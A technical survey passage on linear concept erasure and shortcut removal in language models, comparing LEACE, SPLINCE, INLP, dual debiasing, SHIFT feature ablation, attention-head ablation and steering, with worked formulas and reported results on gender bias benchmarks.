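Erasure can leave part of a concept behind, but it can also remove information the developer wanted to keep. The loss depends partly on how much the concept and the label share directions in the model's activations, and partly on whether the model has combined the two into a feature its predictions depend on.

### The angle between concept and label

Let $\tilde{x}$ be an activation vector that LEACE has centered and whitened, so its entries are uncorrelated with variance 1, and let $g$ be its covariance with the label $y$. The least-squares linear prediction of $y$ is then $g^\top \tilde{x}$ plus a constant, and the variance it explains is $\|g\|^2$.

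Let $c$ be a vector of length 1 that points along the covariance with a two-class concept. LEACE removes each vector's component along $c$, so the covariance with the label becomes $g' = g - (c^\top g)\,c$. The explained variance is now

$$\|g'\|^2 = \|g\|^2 - (c^\top g)^2 = (1-\rho^2)\,\|g\|^2, \qquad \rho = \frac{c^\top g}{\|g\|},$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. At $\rho = 0.6$, 64% of the linearly explained variance remains, and at $\rho = 0.9$ only 19% does. Undoing the whitening doesn't change this, because a linear predictor can adjust its weights to compensate.

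The cosine is also the correlation between the best linear prediction of the concept and the best linear prediction of the label. If both predictions are exact, it equals the correlation between concept and label in the data. Suppose the people in a set of biographies are half women and half men, and half nurses and half professors. Let $y$ be 1 for nurses and −1 for professors, let $z$ be 1 for women and −1 for men, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between $y$ and $z$. The best linear score that remains after erasing gender is $y - \rho z$.

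| | $\rho = 0.6$ | $\rho = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses and male professors, as a share of everyone | 80% | 95% |
| Explained variance that remains | 64% | 19% |
| Score of a female nurse (1 before erasure) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Score of a male nurse (1 before erasure) | 1.6 | 1.9 |

A positive score means "nurse", so every answer is still right, but female nurses are now much closer to the boundary. If a later step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, erasure lowers accuracy on female nurses from 99% to 84% at $\rho = 0.6$ and to 60% at $\rho = 0.9$, while accuracy on male nurses rises slightly. The loss of explained variance therefore doesn't determine the loss of accuracy, and in this example erasure harms the people for whom gender was a correct clue.

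The relevant cosine is the one between the whitened vectors. In the four biographies that illustrated INLP and LEACE earlier, the covariances with gender and profession are (0, 2) and (1, −1), and their cosine is −0.71. After whitening, the cosine is 0, which is why LEACE could erase gender there without losing any information about profession.

The loss can be much larger on real data. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) tested erasure on biographies in which gender and profession matched 90% of the time. LEACE kept 7% of the squared covariance between the activations and the profession label, while SAL, a similar eraser that skips the whitening, kept 0.1%. These shares are for the unwhitened vectors, so they need not equal $1-\rho^2$.

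Some pairs of concepts are easy to separate. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, found that in HuBERT, a speech model, information about speech sounds is largely separate from information about who is speaking. They also note that no method can avoid damage if the two concepts are entangled. They used separate data to fit the eraser, train the probes and test them, and found that LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit it. On new data, the probes could still detect some of the erased concept.

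### Keeping one direction while deleting another

A developer might try to delete the concept while leaving the label's direction exactly as it was. Samanta and colleagues prove that any linear edit that does this has to stretch some vectors. Let $u$ be the direction to keep and $v$ the direction to delete, both of length 1 and with cosine $\rho$. The edit $P$ must satisfy $Pu = u$ and $Pv = 0$. Split $u$ into a part along $v$ and a part along a perpendicular direction $s$:

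$$u = \rho v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; s.$$

Applying $P$ to both sides gives $u = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; Ps$. The edit therefore turns $s$, which has length 1, into a vector of length

$$\|Ps\| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

This factor is 1.25 at $\rho = 0.6$ and 2.29 at $\rho = 0.9$. Anything else along $s$, including noise, grows by the same factor. If the two directions coincide or are exactly opposite, no linear edit can keep one and delete the other.

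Accepting an imperfect result helps only to some extent. Suppose the edit may stretch no vector by more than a factor $K$, changes $u$ by a distance $\delta$, and leaves a remnant of $v$ of length $\epsilon$. Then

$$\delta + |\rho|\,\epsilon \;\ge\; 1 - K\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

With no stretching ($K = 1$) and complete deletion ($\epsilon = 0$), the edit has to change $u$ by at least 0.20 at $\rho = 0.6$ and by at least 0.56 at $\rho = 0.9$.

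Samanta and colleagues measured the damage in their small autoencoders, where features A and B point in opposite directions. Fitting LEACE to remove B raised the average squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.044, and removing B's direction outright raised it to 0.046. Dividing B's output by 17 didn't affect A, but the smaller output still distinguished inputs with B from those without it as well as before. As they point out, these results don't contradict LEACE's guarantee, which doesn't cover the accuracy of other outputs.

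### Word overlap and exclamation marks

In language tasks, erasing a feature can lower accuracy even when the feature has no correlation with the label. Joshi and colleagues compared word overlap, which they class as a necessary feature, with irrelevant exclamation marks they had added to MNLI. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on subsets of the data in which the feature and the label were independent, then applied INLP to the model's final representations. Over successive rounds, they trained linear classifiers on the edited representations to test how well they could still predict the feature and the inference label. They report label accuracy for the group that erasure affected most, which for overlap was the pairs that share most of their words but aren't entailments.

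After about 300 rounds, the probe's accuracy at detecting overlap had dropped substantially, and task accuracy had fallen sharply too. Removing the exclamation marks hardly changed task accuracy.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to composite features. A model can't use overlap properly without also working out who did what to whom, so its later layers presumably represent the combination. A probe can detect the original feature from such a combination, since a review that contains "not good" also contains "not". INLP continues until probes can no longer detect the feature, so it also removes the combinations, which the classifier needs to predict the label. Removing exclamation marks doesn't cause this loss because they don't combine with anything that matters to the task.

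They tested the idea on two tasks using artificial sequences of symbols. In the first, the label depended only on whether the first two symbols were identical, and the suspect feature, the presence of the symbol 2, was irrelevant. In the second, the presence of a 2 reversed the label. They then varied how strongly the presence of a 2 correlated with the label in training. In the first task, the feature became harder to read from the trained model as the correlation weakened. In the second, it stayed easy to read even with no correlation.

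The contrast was similar on real sentences. Readability here is how much the representation helps to compress a list of which examples have the feature, so a higher number means the feature is easier to read. Balancing the training data reduced this number from 47.6 to 10.2 for the exclamation marks but barely changed it for overlap (3.5 before, 3.6 after). Two other debiasing methods raised it slightly for overlap, but they also did little to lower it for the exclamation marks. Finding a necessary feature in a model's representation is therefore poor evidence that the model still uses it as a shortcut.

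INLP gives only a crude measure of the harm erasure does. Three hundred rounds remove about 300 of the 1,024 directions in RoBERTa-large's representation, and Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, warn that INLP also makes random changes to representations. The same procedure did little harm in the exclamation-mark case, so that case is a reasonable control for random damage. But it doesn't rule out that the overlap probes picked up nearby task features, as INLP did in the four biographies even though gender and profession were uncorrelated. BERT also lost accuracy under LEACE in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment, which suggests that the drop is not just an artifact of INLP, but they erased several features at once from a model trained on unbalanced data.

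The experiment also shows a limit of the variance formula, which covers only what a linear predictor can extract at the edited layer. Because the feature and label were independent, $\rho$ should have been close to zero if the representation encoded both well, and a single linear erasure should have done almost no damage.

In Eisenstein's balanced restaurant reviews, for example, an early layer might store the verb ("is" or "isn't") and the adjective separately. A linear predictor could explain none of the variance in sentiment at that layer, so erasing the verb there wouldn't reduce the explained variance. But it would lower accuracy from 100% to 50%, because later layers would no longer have the verb to combine with the adjective. Erasing the verb after a later layer had combined the two words could leave the sentiment intact.

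### Preserving the covariance with the label

Holstege and colleagues designed an eraser that protects a chosen label. They first called it SPLICE, and Holstege and colleagues published it as SPLINCE. Like LEACE, it changes the vectors as little as possible on average while removing their covariance with the concept $z$, but it adds a second condition:

$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}\,\|Px - x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(Px, z) = 0, \quad \mathrm{Cov}(Px, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(x, y).$$

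Their first theorem gives the unique solution. For a single concept direction and a single label direction, and in whitened coordinates, it simplifies to

$$\tilde{P} = I - \frac{c\,(c - \rho\,\hat{g})^\top}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\hat{g}$ is $g$ rescaled to length 1. Multiplying out confirms that $\tilde{P}c = 0$ and $\tilde{P}\hat{g} = \hat{g}$. The edit also stretches vectors by exactly the minimum that Samanta and colleagues' bound allows. If $\rho = 0$, it is identical to LEACE.

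Both methods move each vector along $c$ and differ only in how far. In LEACE, the distance depends on how strongly the vector indicates the concept. In SPLINCE, it depends on how strongly the vector indicates the concept beyond what the label predicts, so a female nurse's vector moves less than a female professor's.

The second condition applies to the whole covariance vector. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* points out that preserving only the vector's length would be a weaker requirement. A vector of the same length could point in a different direction, and a later layer that reads the original direction wouldn't detect it.

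Here are the scores for nurses in the example with $\rho = 0.6$ when the classifier is trained before the edit and not retrained afterward. The scores for professors are the same with the signs reversed.

| | Before | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Average over all nurses | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |

SPLINCE restores the average, but not the individual scores. Its scores are LEACE's divided by 0.64, so they contain the same information.

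Holstege and colleagues' second theorem generalizes this. The kernel of a projection is the set of vectors that it turns into zero. If two projections have the same kernel, and someone retrains a linear classifier after each of them without regularization, the two classifiers make the same predictions. To see why, call the projections $P_1$ and $P_2$. The difference between $x$ and $P_2x$ lies in the kernel of $P_2$, so $P_1$ also turns it into zero, and hence

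$$P_1 x = P_1 P_2 x.$$

A classifier with weights $w$ on $P_1x$ therefore gives the same output as one with weights $P_1^\top w$ on $P_2x$, and the same argument works in reverse, so training on either projection finds the same best predictions. SPLINCE and LEACE have the same kernel, so SPLINCE cannot recover any label information that LEACE destroys, and the 64% and 19% figures apply to both.

SPLINCE can still help when the later layers are frozen (not retrained after the edit), as is usual when editing a large language model. A frozen layer can't rescale its inputs, so it matters whether the label's signal arrives at its original strength. SPLINCE can also help when the developer retrains the classifier with regularization, which penalizes large weights. In the example, a classifier needs weights 25% larger after LEACE than after SPLINCE to produce the same scores, so the penalty limits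 how fully it uses the signal. Holstege and colleagues confirmed that the gap between the methods disappears as the regularization weakens. On the full Bias in Bios dataset, they found no difference after retraining.

### Factual and stereotyped gender in Llama models

Language models need some information about gender. The next word after "The king laughed because" should probably be "he", since being male is part of what "king" means. "The salesperson laughed because" gives no reason to prefer "he" to "she", so a model that prefers one is relying on a stereotype. Factual gender and stereotypes overlap in a model's activations because both affect the choice of pronoun.

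Holstege and colleagues erased the stereotype from Meta's openly available Llama language models and used SPLINCE to protect factual gender. Each test word has a stereotype score and a factual score, which run from −1 for female to 1 for male in this kind of test. The researchers estimated how each score affects the odds of a male pronoun. The figures for Llama 3 8B are the multipliers on those odds for a one-point rise in the score, so 1 means no effect.

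| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | Factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| After LEACE | Below 1 | 7.68 |
| After SPLINCE | Below 1 | 13.43 |

If "he" and "she" are otherwise equally likely, the unedited model gives "he" a probability of 95% after a word such as "king". LEACE reduces this to 88% and SPLINCE to 93%. For a profession with a fully male stereotype but no factual gender, the unedited model gives "he" a probability of 80%, and either edit reduces this to slightly below 50%. SPLINCE thus removes the stereotype about as thoroughly as LEACE and loses much less information about factual gender. This agrees with the second theorem, which predicts that SPLINCE has an advantage when editing a frozen model.

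In Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE raised the factual multiplier above its original value. The increase was larger when the researchers edited several layers, with the multiplier rising from 15.71 to 37.94 in one test and to 78.17 in another. They count a high factual multiplier as a success, but an increase this large means the edit changed the model's behavior, even though it preserved the intended covariance exactly.

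The nurse example shows how this can happen. Before the edit, the score was $y$. After SPLINCE with $\rho = 0.6$, it is $(y - 0.6z)/0.64$. With $z$ held fixed, the effect of $y$ has grown from 1 to 1.56, and the effect of $z$ has gone from 0 to −0.94. These changes cancel in the overall covariance only while $y$ and $z$ stay correlated. Holstege and colleagues chose test words whose stereotype and factual scores were uncorrelated, so the changes would not cancel there. This may explain both the raised factual multipliers and the slightly reversed stereotypes. It can't be the full explanation, because LEACE leaves the effect of $y$ at 1 in the example but clearly weakened factual gender in Llama 3.

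For "king", a stronger link to "he" does little harm, because "he" is nearly always right. But many factual cues depend on context. Some speakers call a woman who leads a meeting "the chairman", and a model with a strengthened link between "chairman" and "he" would probably infer "she" from her name less often. An edit that removes one shortcut could therefore strengthen another. A stricter test of preservation would count both increases and decreases in probability relative to the original model.

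### Sparing the dimensions that encode factual gender

A few months earlier, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, had approached the same problem in Llama models by changing the weights of several layers. They prove that LEACE leaves factual gender untouched if the stereotype and factual gender are independent given the activations, and if the directions along which they covary with the activations are perpendicular. The second condition is the case $\rho = 0$. They consider the first unlikely to hold in practice, so they use a method without this guarantee. It splits the part of the activations that covaries with gender into perpendicular dimensions, compares how strongly each one covaries with the stereotype and with factual gender, and keeps those that mostly encode factual gender.

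The stereotype was identified from prompts with 219 professions, and factual gender from 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". In Llama 2 13B, factual gender was concentrated in a few dimensions, while the stereotype was spread over many. In the first edited layer, the method erased 712 dimensions and kept 12. This removed 99.6% of the covariance with the stereotype, but also 69.4% of the covariance with factual gender. Across the 12 edited layers, the loss for factual gender ranged from 54% to 69%.

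They measured the effect on the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she", so 0 means no effect, and the figures can't be compared with Holstege and colleagues' multipliers. Each cell gives the effect of the stereotype first, then the effect of factual gender.

| Model | Unedited | LEACE | Dual debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 / 0.311 | 0.118 / 0.171 | 0.128 / 0.187 |
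| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 / 0.322 | 0.098 / 0.159 | 0.119 / 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 / 0.333 | 0.084 / 0.157 | 0.140 / 0.209 |

LEACE removed about half of the effect of factual gender in all three models. Dual debiasing kept more of that effect but also more of the stereotype, so part of its advantage may come from editing less. In Llama 3 8B, it kept 63% of the factual effect, compared with 47% for LEACE, but also 53% of the stereotype, compared with 32%. The result is more convincing for Llama 2 13B, where it kept 64% of the factual effect, compared with 49% for LEACE, and 49% of the stereotype, compared with 40%.

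The results are more favorable on a second test, WinoBias, which checks whether a model links pronouns to the right people and compares its accuracy on sentences that fit a stereotype with its accuracy on sentences that contradict it. In Llama 3 8B, this gap fell from 36.8 points to 18.8 with LEACE and to 18.7 with dual debiasing. Dual debiasing therefore retained factual information without leaving more stereotyping on this test than LEACE did.

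Performance also fell somewhat on tasks unrelated to gender. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on one part of ARC, a set of science questions, fell from 67.1% to 63.0% with LEACE and to 63.5% with dual debiasing. Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that they may have edited too many layers in this model.

Losing factual gender is a bigger problem in translation, because languages such as German and Czech mark gender on many words that are unmarked in English. "The doctor" must become "der Arzt" or "die Ärztin", and the only clue may be a pronoun later in the sentence. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a translation model based on Llama 2 13B, and scored how well it chose the grammatical gender of professions. The first number in each cell is the gap between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. The second is the gap between men and women.

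| Edit | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 / 3.7 | 26.3 / 2.1 |
| LEACE | 20.5 / 10.0 | 21.6 / 17.7 |
| Dual debiasing, sparing few dimensions | 22.6 / 3.3 | 18.0 / 14.6 |
| Dual debiasing, sparing more dimensions | 22.1 / −10.1 | 22.4 / 7.2 |

LEACE reduced the stereotype gap in both languages but widened the gap between men and women. In Czech, that gap grew from 2.1 to 17.7 points, and sparing more of the factual dimensions brought it down to 7.2. In German, sparing a few dimensions returned the gap to about its original size, and sparing more produced a gap of 10.1 points in favor of women.

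## Ablating and steering shortcut features in language models

Erasure methods such as LEACE and SPLINCE need examples labeled for the concept, so the developer must know in advance which shortcut to look for. Marks and colleagues proposed Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), which does not have this requirement. In SHIFT, a person looks through the internal features that a classifier uses and switches off the ones that seem irrelevant to the task.

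### SHIFT on professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues tried SHIFT on their ambiguous set of biographies, in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The labels don't show whether the classifier should learn profession or gender. With two language models, Pythia-70M and Google's Gemma-2-2B, they took these steps:

1. Train a linear classifier on the model's activations for the ambiguous set.
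2. Split the activations into sparse autoencoder features, and estimate how much each one affects the classifier's loss.
3. For each influential feature, read the texts on which it is most active and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
5. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same ambiguous set, using the edited activations.

The effect in step 2 is the change in the loss $m$ on a text $x$ when someone sets the feature's activation $a$ to zero:

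$$\mathrm{IE} = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x) \approx -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

Measuring exactly how much removing each feature changes the loss would take a separate run of the model for every feature. The approximation instead uses the slope of the loss with respect to each feature's activation, which one backward pass gives for all features. For example, if a feature has an activation of 3 and a slope of −0.2, removing it should raise the loss by about 0.6. Because the slope can change between zero and the actual activation, Marks and colleagues combined the slopes at ten points in that range.

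They judged 55 of the remaining 67 features in Pythia irrelevant, and 43 of the remaining 46 in Gemma. A typical irrelevant feature promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They then tested the classifiers on the balanced set, which had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the gender figure, they scored the same answers as if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman", so 50% is the ideal.

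| | Pythia-70M: profession / gender / worst group | Gemma-2-2B: profession / gender / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 / 87.4 / 24.4 | 67.7 / 81.9 / 18.2 |
| Random features set to zero | 61.8 / 87.5 / 24.4 | 67.3 / 82.3 / 18.0 |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5 / 54.0 / 76.0 | 76.0 / 51.5 / 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 52.0 / 89.0 | 95.0 / 52.4 / 92.9 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 49.4 / 91.9 | 95.0 / 50.6 / 93.1 |

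With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as training on balanced data, although it used no balanced labels. Ablating individual neurons worked much less well. Even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to pick the neurons most involved in gender, Pythia's worst-group accuracy rose only to 41.5%, because the same neurons also helped to identify the profession.

These figures also show how much removing gender reduced accuracy on people with the typical gender for their profession. An answer about a male professor or a female nurse is either right on both scores or wrong on both, while an answer about a female professor or a male nurse is right on exactly one. Accuracy on male professors and female nurses is therefore the sum of the two scores minus 50.

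| | Typical gender | Other gender |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Pythia, SHIFT with retraining | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Gemma, original | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemma, SHIFT with retraining | 97.4 | 92.6 |

SHIFT lowered accuracy by 4.2 points in Pythia and 2.2 in Gemma where gender was a correct clue, and raised it by 66.6 and 56.8 points where gender pointed to the wrong profession. It therefore improves overall accuracy when more than about 6% of the people (for Pythia) or 4% (for Gemma) have the less typical gender for their profession. Female professors are common in the full dataset, so removing gender is clearly worthwhile for this task.

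The task may not need such an elaborate method. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the task is too simple to validate SHIFT because much of the gender information is in particular words. In one experiment, a classifier trained on biased biographies with gender-related words removed scored 92.7% on unbiased data, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on unbiased biographies. But deleting words works only for a shortcut that someone has already noticed, whereas SHIFT can reveal one that nobody suspected. SHIFT's results also don't seem limited to very small models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on models as large as Gemma-2-9B, and its own method of choosing features did about as well as SHIFT.

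### The spurious-correlation-removal score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. The better an autoencoder separates gender from profession, the more ablating its gender features should improve a biased classifier. They replaced the human judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reads the texts that most activate a feature and rates how closely the feature relates to each concept.

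A faster version needs no judge. It trains a linear probe to predict gender and ablates the features that contribute most to the probe's output. The contribution of feature $a$ to the probe for concept $c$ is

$$I(a, c) = (d_a \cdot P)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}}).$$

Here $d_a$ is the feature's direction and $P$ is the probe's weight vector, so the first factor measures how strongly the feature moves the probe's output. The second factor is the difference between the feature's average activation on texts with the concept and on texts without it, so a feature equally active on both gets a contribution of zero. Scores with and without the judge's filter were highly correlated ($r = 0.81$).

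The spurious-correlation-removal score compares the improvement in profession accuracy on balanced data with the largest improvement available:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. The score is 0 if the ablation doesn't improve accuracy and 1 if it raises accuracy to $A_{\text{oracle}}$. Using the accuracies Marks and colleagues report, SHIFT without retraining scores $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$ for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma.

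A low score can mean that gender information remains or that the ablation has damaged the evidence about profession. Reading the score alongside gender accuracy distinguishes the two. Gemma's score of 0.30 reflects damage, since its gender accuracy was already down to 51.5% but its accuracy on people with the typical gender had fallen from 99.6% to 77.5%.

Recent scores can be very low. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight autoencoders for Pythia-70M in two ways. In bagging, all eight learn the same activations from different random starting points. In boosting, each one learns what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. For comparison, they also trained a single large autoencoder with as many features as the eight together. They ablated the 20 features most related to gender and obtained these scores:

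| | Professor / nurse | Architect / journalist | Surgeon / psychologist | Attorney / teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single large autoencoder | 0.047 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Bagging | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Boosting | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.029 |

The best result closed less than 7% of the gap on the same small model where SHIFT closed 86%. But Marks and colleagues ablated 55 features from many parts of the model, while Gadgil and colleagues ablated 20 from a single layer. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging did worst because it produces many near-copies of each gender feature, so removing 20 features leaves other copies in place. The scores are useful for comparing autoencoders under the same settings, but they don't show how well ablation can work.

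The score also assumes that the shortcut carries no useful information. The balanced set makes gender useless for predicting profession, so a classifier could ignore gender and still be perfect. A model that could no longer link "king" with "he" could still score 1. Karvonen and colleagues introduced a companion measure, targeted probe perturbation, which ablates the features for one class and checks whether classifiers for related classes get worse. This detects damage to related concepts, but not the loss of valid uses of the ablated feature itself.

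### Factual gender after ablation

To test whether ablation removes valid uses of gender, a benchmark needs factual questions that a model can answer only by using gender. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) introduces a benchmark with both these questions and stereotyped ones. One factual prompt is "The woman is nice, isn't", which the model should complete with "she". One stereotyped prompt asks for the gender of "the nurturing person".

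They used the stereotyped prompts to find the neurons that contributed most to gendered answers, then set the top 10 or 50 to zero. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the factually correct or stereotypical answer.

| Neurons set to zero | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 63.6 | 90.1 |
| 50 | 47.0 | 79.9 |

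Ablating 50 neurons weakened the stereotypes considerably, and most of the probability that stereotyped answers lost went to neutral ones such as "person". But the ablation also lowered the probability of the right answer to factual prompts by 11.6 points. The model had preferred the right answer for every factual prompt before the ablation, and preferred it for about 90% of them afterward. The tradeoff got worse as more neurons were ablated. The factual loss was about a third of the reduction in stereotyping with 10 neurons, and more than half with 50.

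An ordinary bias benchmark would not reveal this loss. On StereoSet, which contains only stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and nonsensical completions, the same ablation slightly lowered the probability of the stereotype, which looks like progress. Veloso and Schütze also looked for the smallest set of connections that reproduces at least 80% of the model's behavior on each kind of prompt. The connections for predicting gender from stereotypes were enough to predict it from pronouns with no loss, which suggests that the model uses many of the same connections for both.

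Ablating autoencoder features may separate bias from legitimate knowledge better than ablating neurons. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) ablated such features in Gemma-2-9B and tested the model on two tasks. The first was to assign a gender or race to a first name, which they treat as a legitimate use of demographic knowledge. The second was to assign one to a profession, where they count any departure from an even split as bias. Some ablations reduced the bias without making the model worse at names. In one case, accuracy on names rose by 0.75% while the bias in professions fell by 6%.

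A 6% reduction is small, so it is weaker evidence of a clean separation than a large reduction with the same side effects would be. Names are also only one valid use of gender, and Shan and Mueller didn't test words such as "king". Their results for education suggest that the same method may not suit every attribute. When the model had to state what level of education a profession requires, ablating the features that most affected its answers moved those answers further from US labor statistics. Ablating features chosen for their correlation with education levels worked better.

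### Attention heads that react to actors' names

A developer can also switch off the component that turns a shortcut into an answer. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) did this in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, using ActorCorr, the film reviews in which a program replaces actors' names. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify reviews as positive or negative. In 0.3% of the training reviews, they inserted either a "good" actor, who appeared only in positive reviews, or a "bad" one, who appeared only in negative ones. These few reviews made accuracy drop sharply when a review named the actor linked to the opposite sentiment.

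To find the components responsible, they ran the model on a review with the bad actor's name, then on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender. They copied the activations of one component at a time from the second run into the first and measured how much the answer changed. Three attention heads in the last layers had most of the effect. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and these heads moved it from the actor's name to the position where the model gives its answer. An early layer supplied much of the information about the name. Copying only this early layer's effect on the heads, and the heads' effect on the answer, reproduced 57% of the harm the bad actor's name did to positive reviews.

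For the repair, they set the output of such heads to zero. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after.

| Name in the review | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original actor | 82.5 → 82.2 | 72.5 → 73.1 |
| Misleading actor | 62.9 → 81.4 | 31.6 → 61.8 |
| Matching actor | 97.7 → 89.4 | 88.7 → 74.8 |

The average loss from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy on reviews with their original actors hardly changed. By comparison, the strongest IRM penalty lowered accuracy on unmodified reviews by about four points, although with a different model and different training data.

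The bottom row shows how much accuracy the edit loses if the names stay informative: 8.3 and 13.9 points where the name agreed with the label. That loss is acceptable here because the link between name and label was artificial. If a name did indicate quality, as a reliably good director's would, the same edit would remove useful evidence.

The small loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the heads do nothing else. When Eshuijs and colleagues used attention heads to trace the model's decisions on reviews without inserted names, they also found ordinary sentiment words such as "good". They note that later heads can compensate for ablated ones, which could have protected accuracy on ordinary reviews and could also explain why a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 11 points on negative reviews.

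### Measuring how far shortcut and task are entangled

It would help to know before an intervention whether a model has mixed the shortcut with the task. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a simple measure. At each layer, one linear probe predicts the task label and another predicts whether the shortcut is present. If their weight vectors are $w_c$ and $w_s$, the entanglement is the size of the cosine between them:

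$$\mathrm{CDRE} = \left|\frac{w_c^\top w_s}{\|w_c\|\,\|w_s\|}\right|.$$

A value of 0 means the two directions are at right angles, and 1 means they lie on the same line. Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on three tasks, each with a shortcut that agreed with the label in 99% of the training examples. In the first sentiment task, capital letters marked negative sentences. In the second, a prefix naming "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" indicated the label. In the third task, which used MNLI, high word overlap indicated entailment.

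Singh then added a term to the training loss that penalizes alignment between the two directions. The table gives accuracy when the shortcut is absent or uninformative, then accuracy when it always gives the right answer. The second figure is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap.

| Shortcut and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Capital letters, Llama | 69.6 / 99.8 | 79.6 / 99.9 |
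| Capital letters, Gemma | 61.2 / 98.6 | 71.2 / 98.5 |
| Speaker prefix, Llama | 86.0 / 100.0 | 85.8 / 100.0 |
| Speaker prefix, Gemma | 88.2 / 99.7 | 88.0 / 99.6 |
| Word overlap, Llama | 80.2 / 95.2 | 90.2 / 95.0 |
| Word overlap, Gemma | 81.3 / 94.3 | 91.3 / 93.9 |

For capital letters and word overlap, the penalty improved accuracy where the shortcut didn't help and barely reduced it where the shortcut did. Word overlap is the more interesting case, because Singh describes it as sometimes helpful but says models rely on it too much in biased data. The penalty separates the direction for overlap from the direction for the label without deleting overlap from the representation, which may be why accuracy barely fell on the shortcut-consistent pairs.

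The speaker prefix was a negative control. A probe could detect it almost perfectly, but entanglement at the end of training was below 0.01 in both models, and the penalty didn't help. Detecting a shortcut in a model's activations is therefore not enough to predict that removing it will be useful.

There are reasons to be cautious about the measure, however. In the smaller runs that tracked entanglement during training, Llama's values were about the same for the speaker prefix (roughly 0.09 to 0.15) and word overlap (0.10 to 0.15), although the penalty helped with only one of them. Kumar and colleagues also showed that probes meant to detect a shortcut can pick up task features, which would raise the cosine even if the model represented the two separately. All four improvements in the table are exactly 10.0 points, which is a strange coincidence for two models and two unrelated shortcuts.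 Someone should replicate the result before developers rely on it.

### Steering compared with prompting

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested how steering with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire, affects a model's other abilities. Given a plain request such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates texts that do and don't show the behavior, finds the autoencoder features that distinguish them, and chooses new activation values for those features.

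The study used 14 requests, including "concise" and "misleading", and 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, answered every question with no request, with the request in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it showed the requested behavior and how coherent it was.

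| | Llama 8B: behavior / coherence / accuracy | Llama 70B: behavior / coherence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 / 4.6 / 64.1% | 3.09 / 4.9 / 85.5% |
| Prompting | 2.98 / 4.6 / 66.2% | 3.11 / 4.9 / 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 / 2.2 / 46.3% | 3.57 / 3.9 / 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 / 2.5 / 52.9% | 3.33 / 4.4 / 79.0% |

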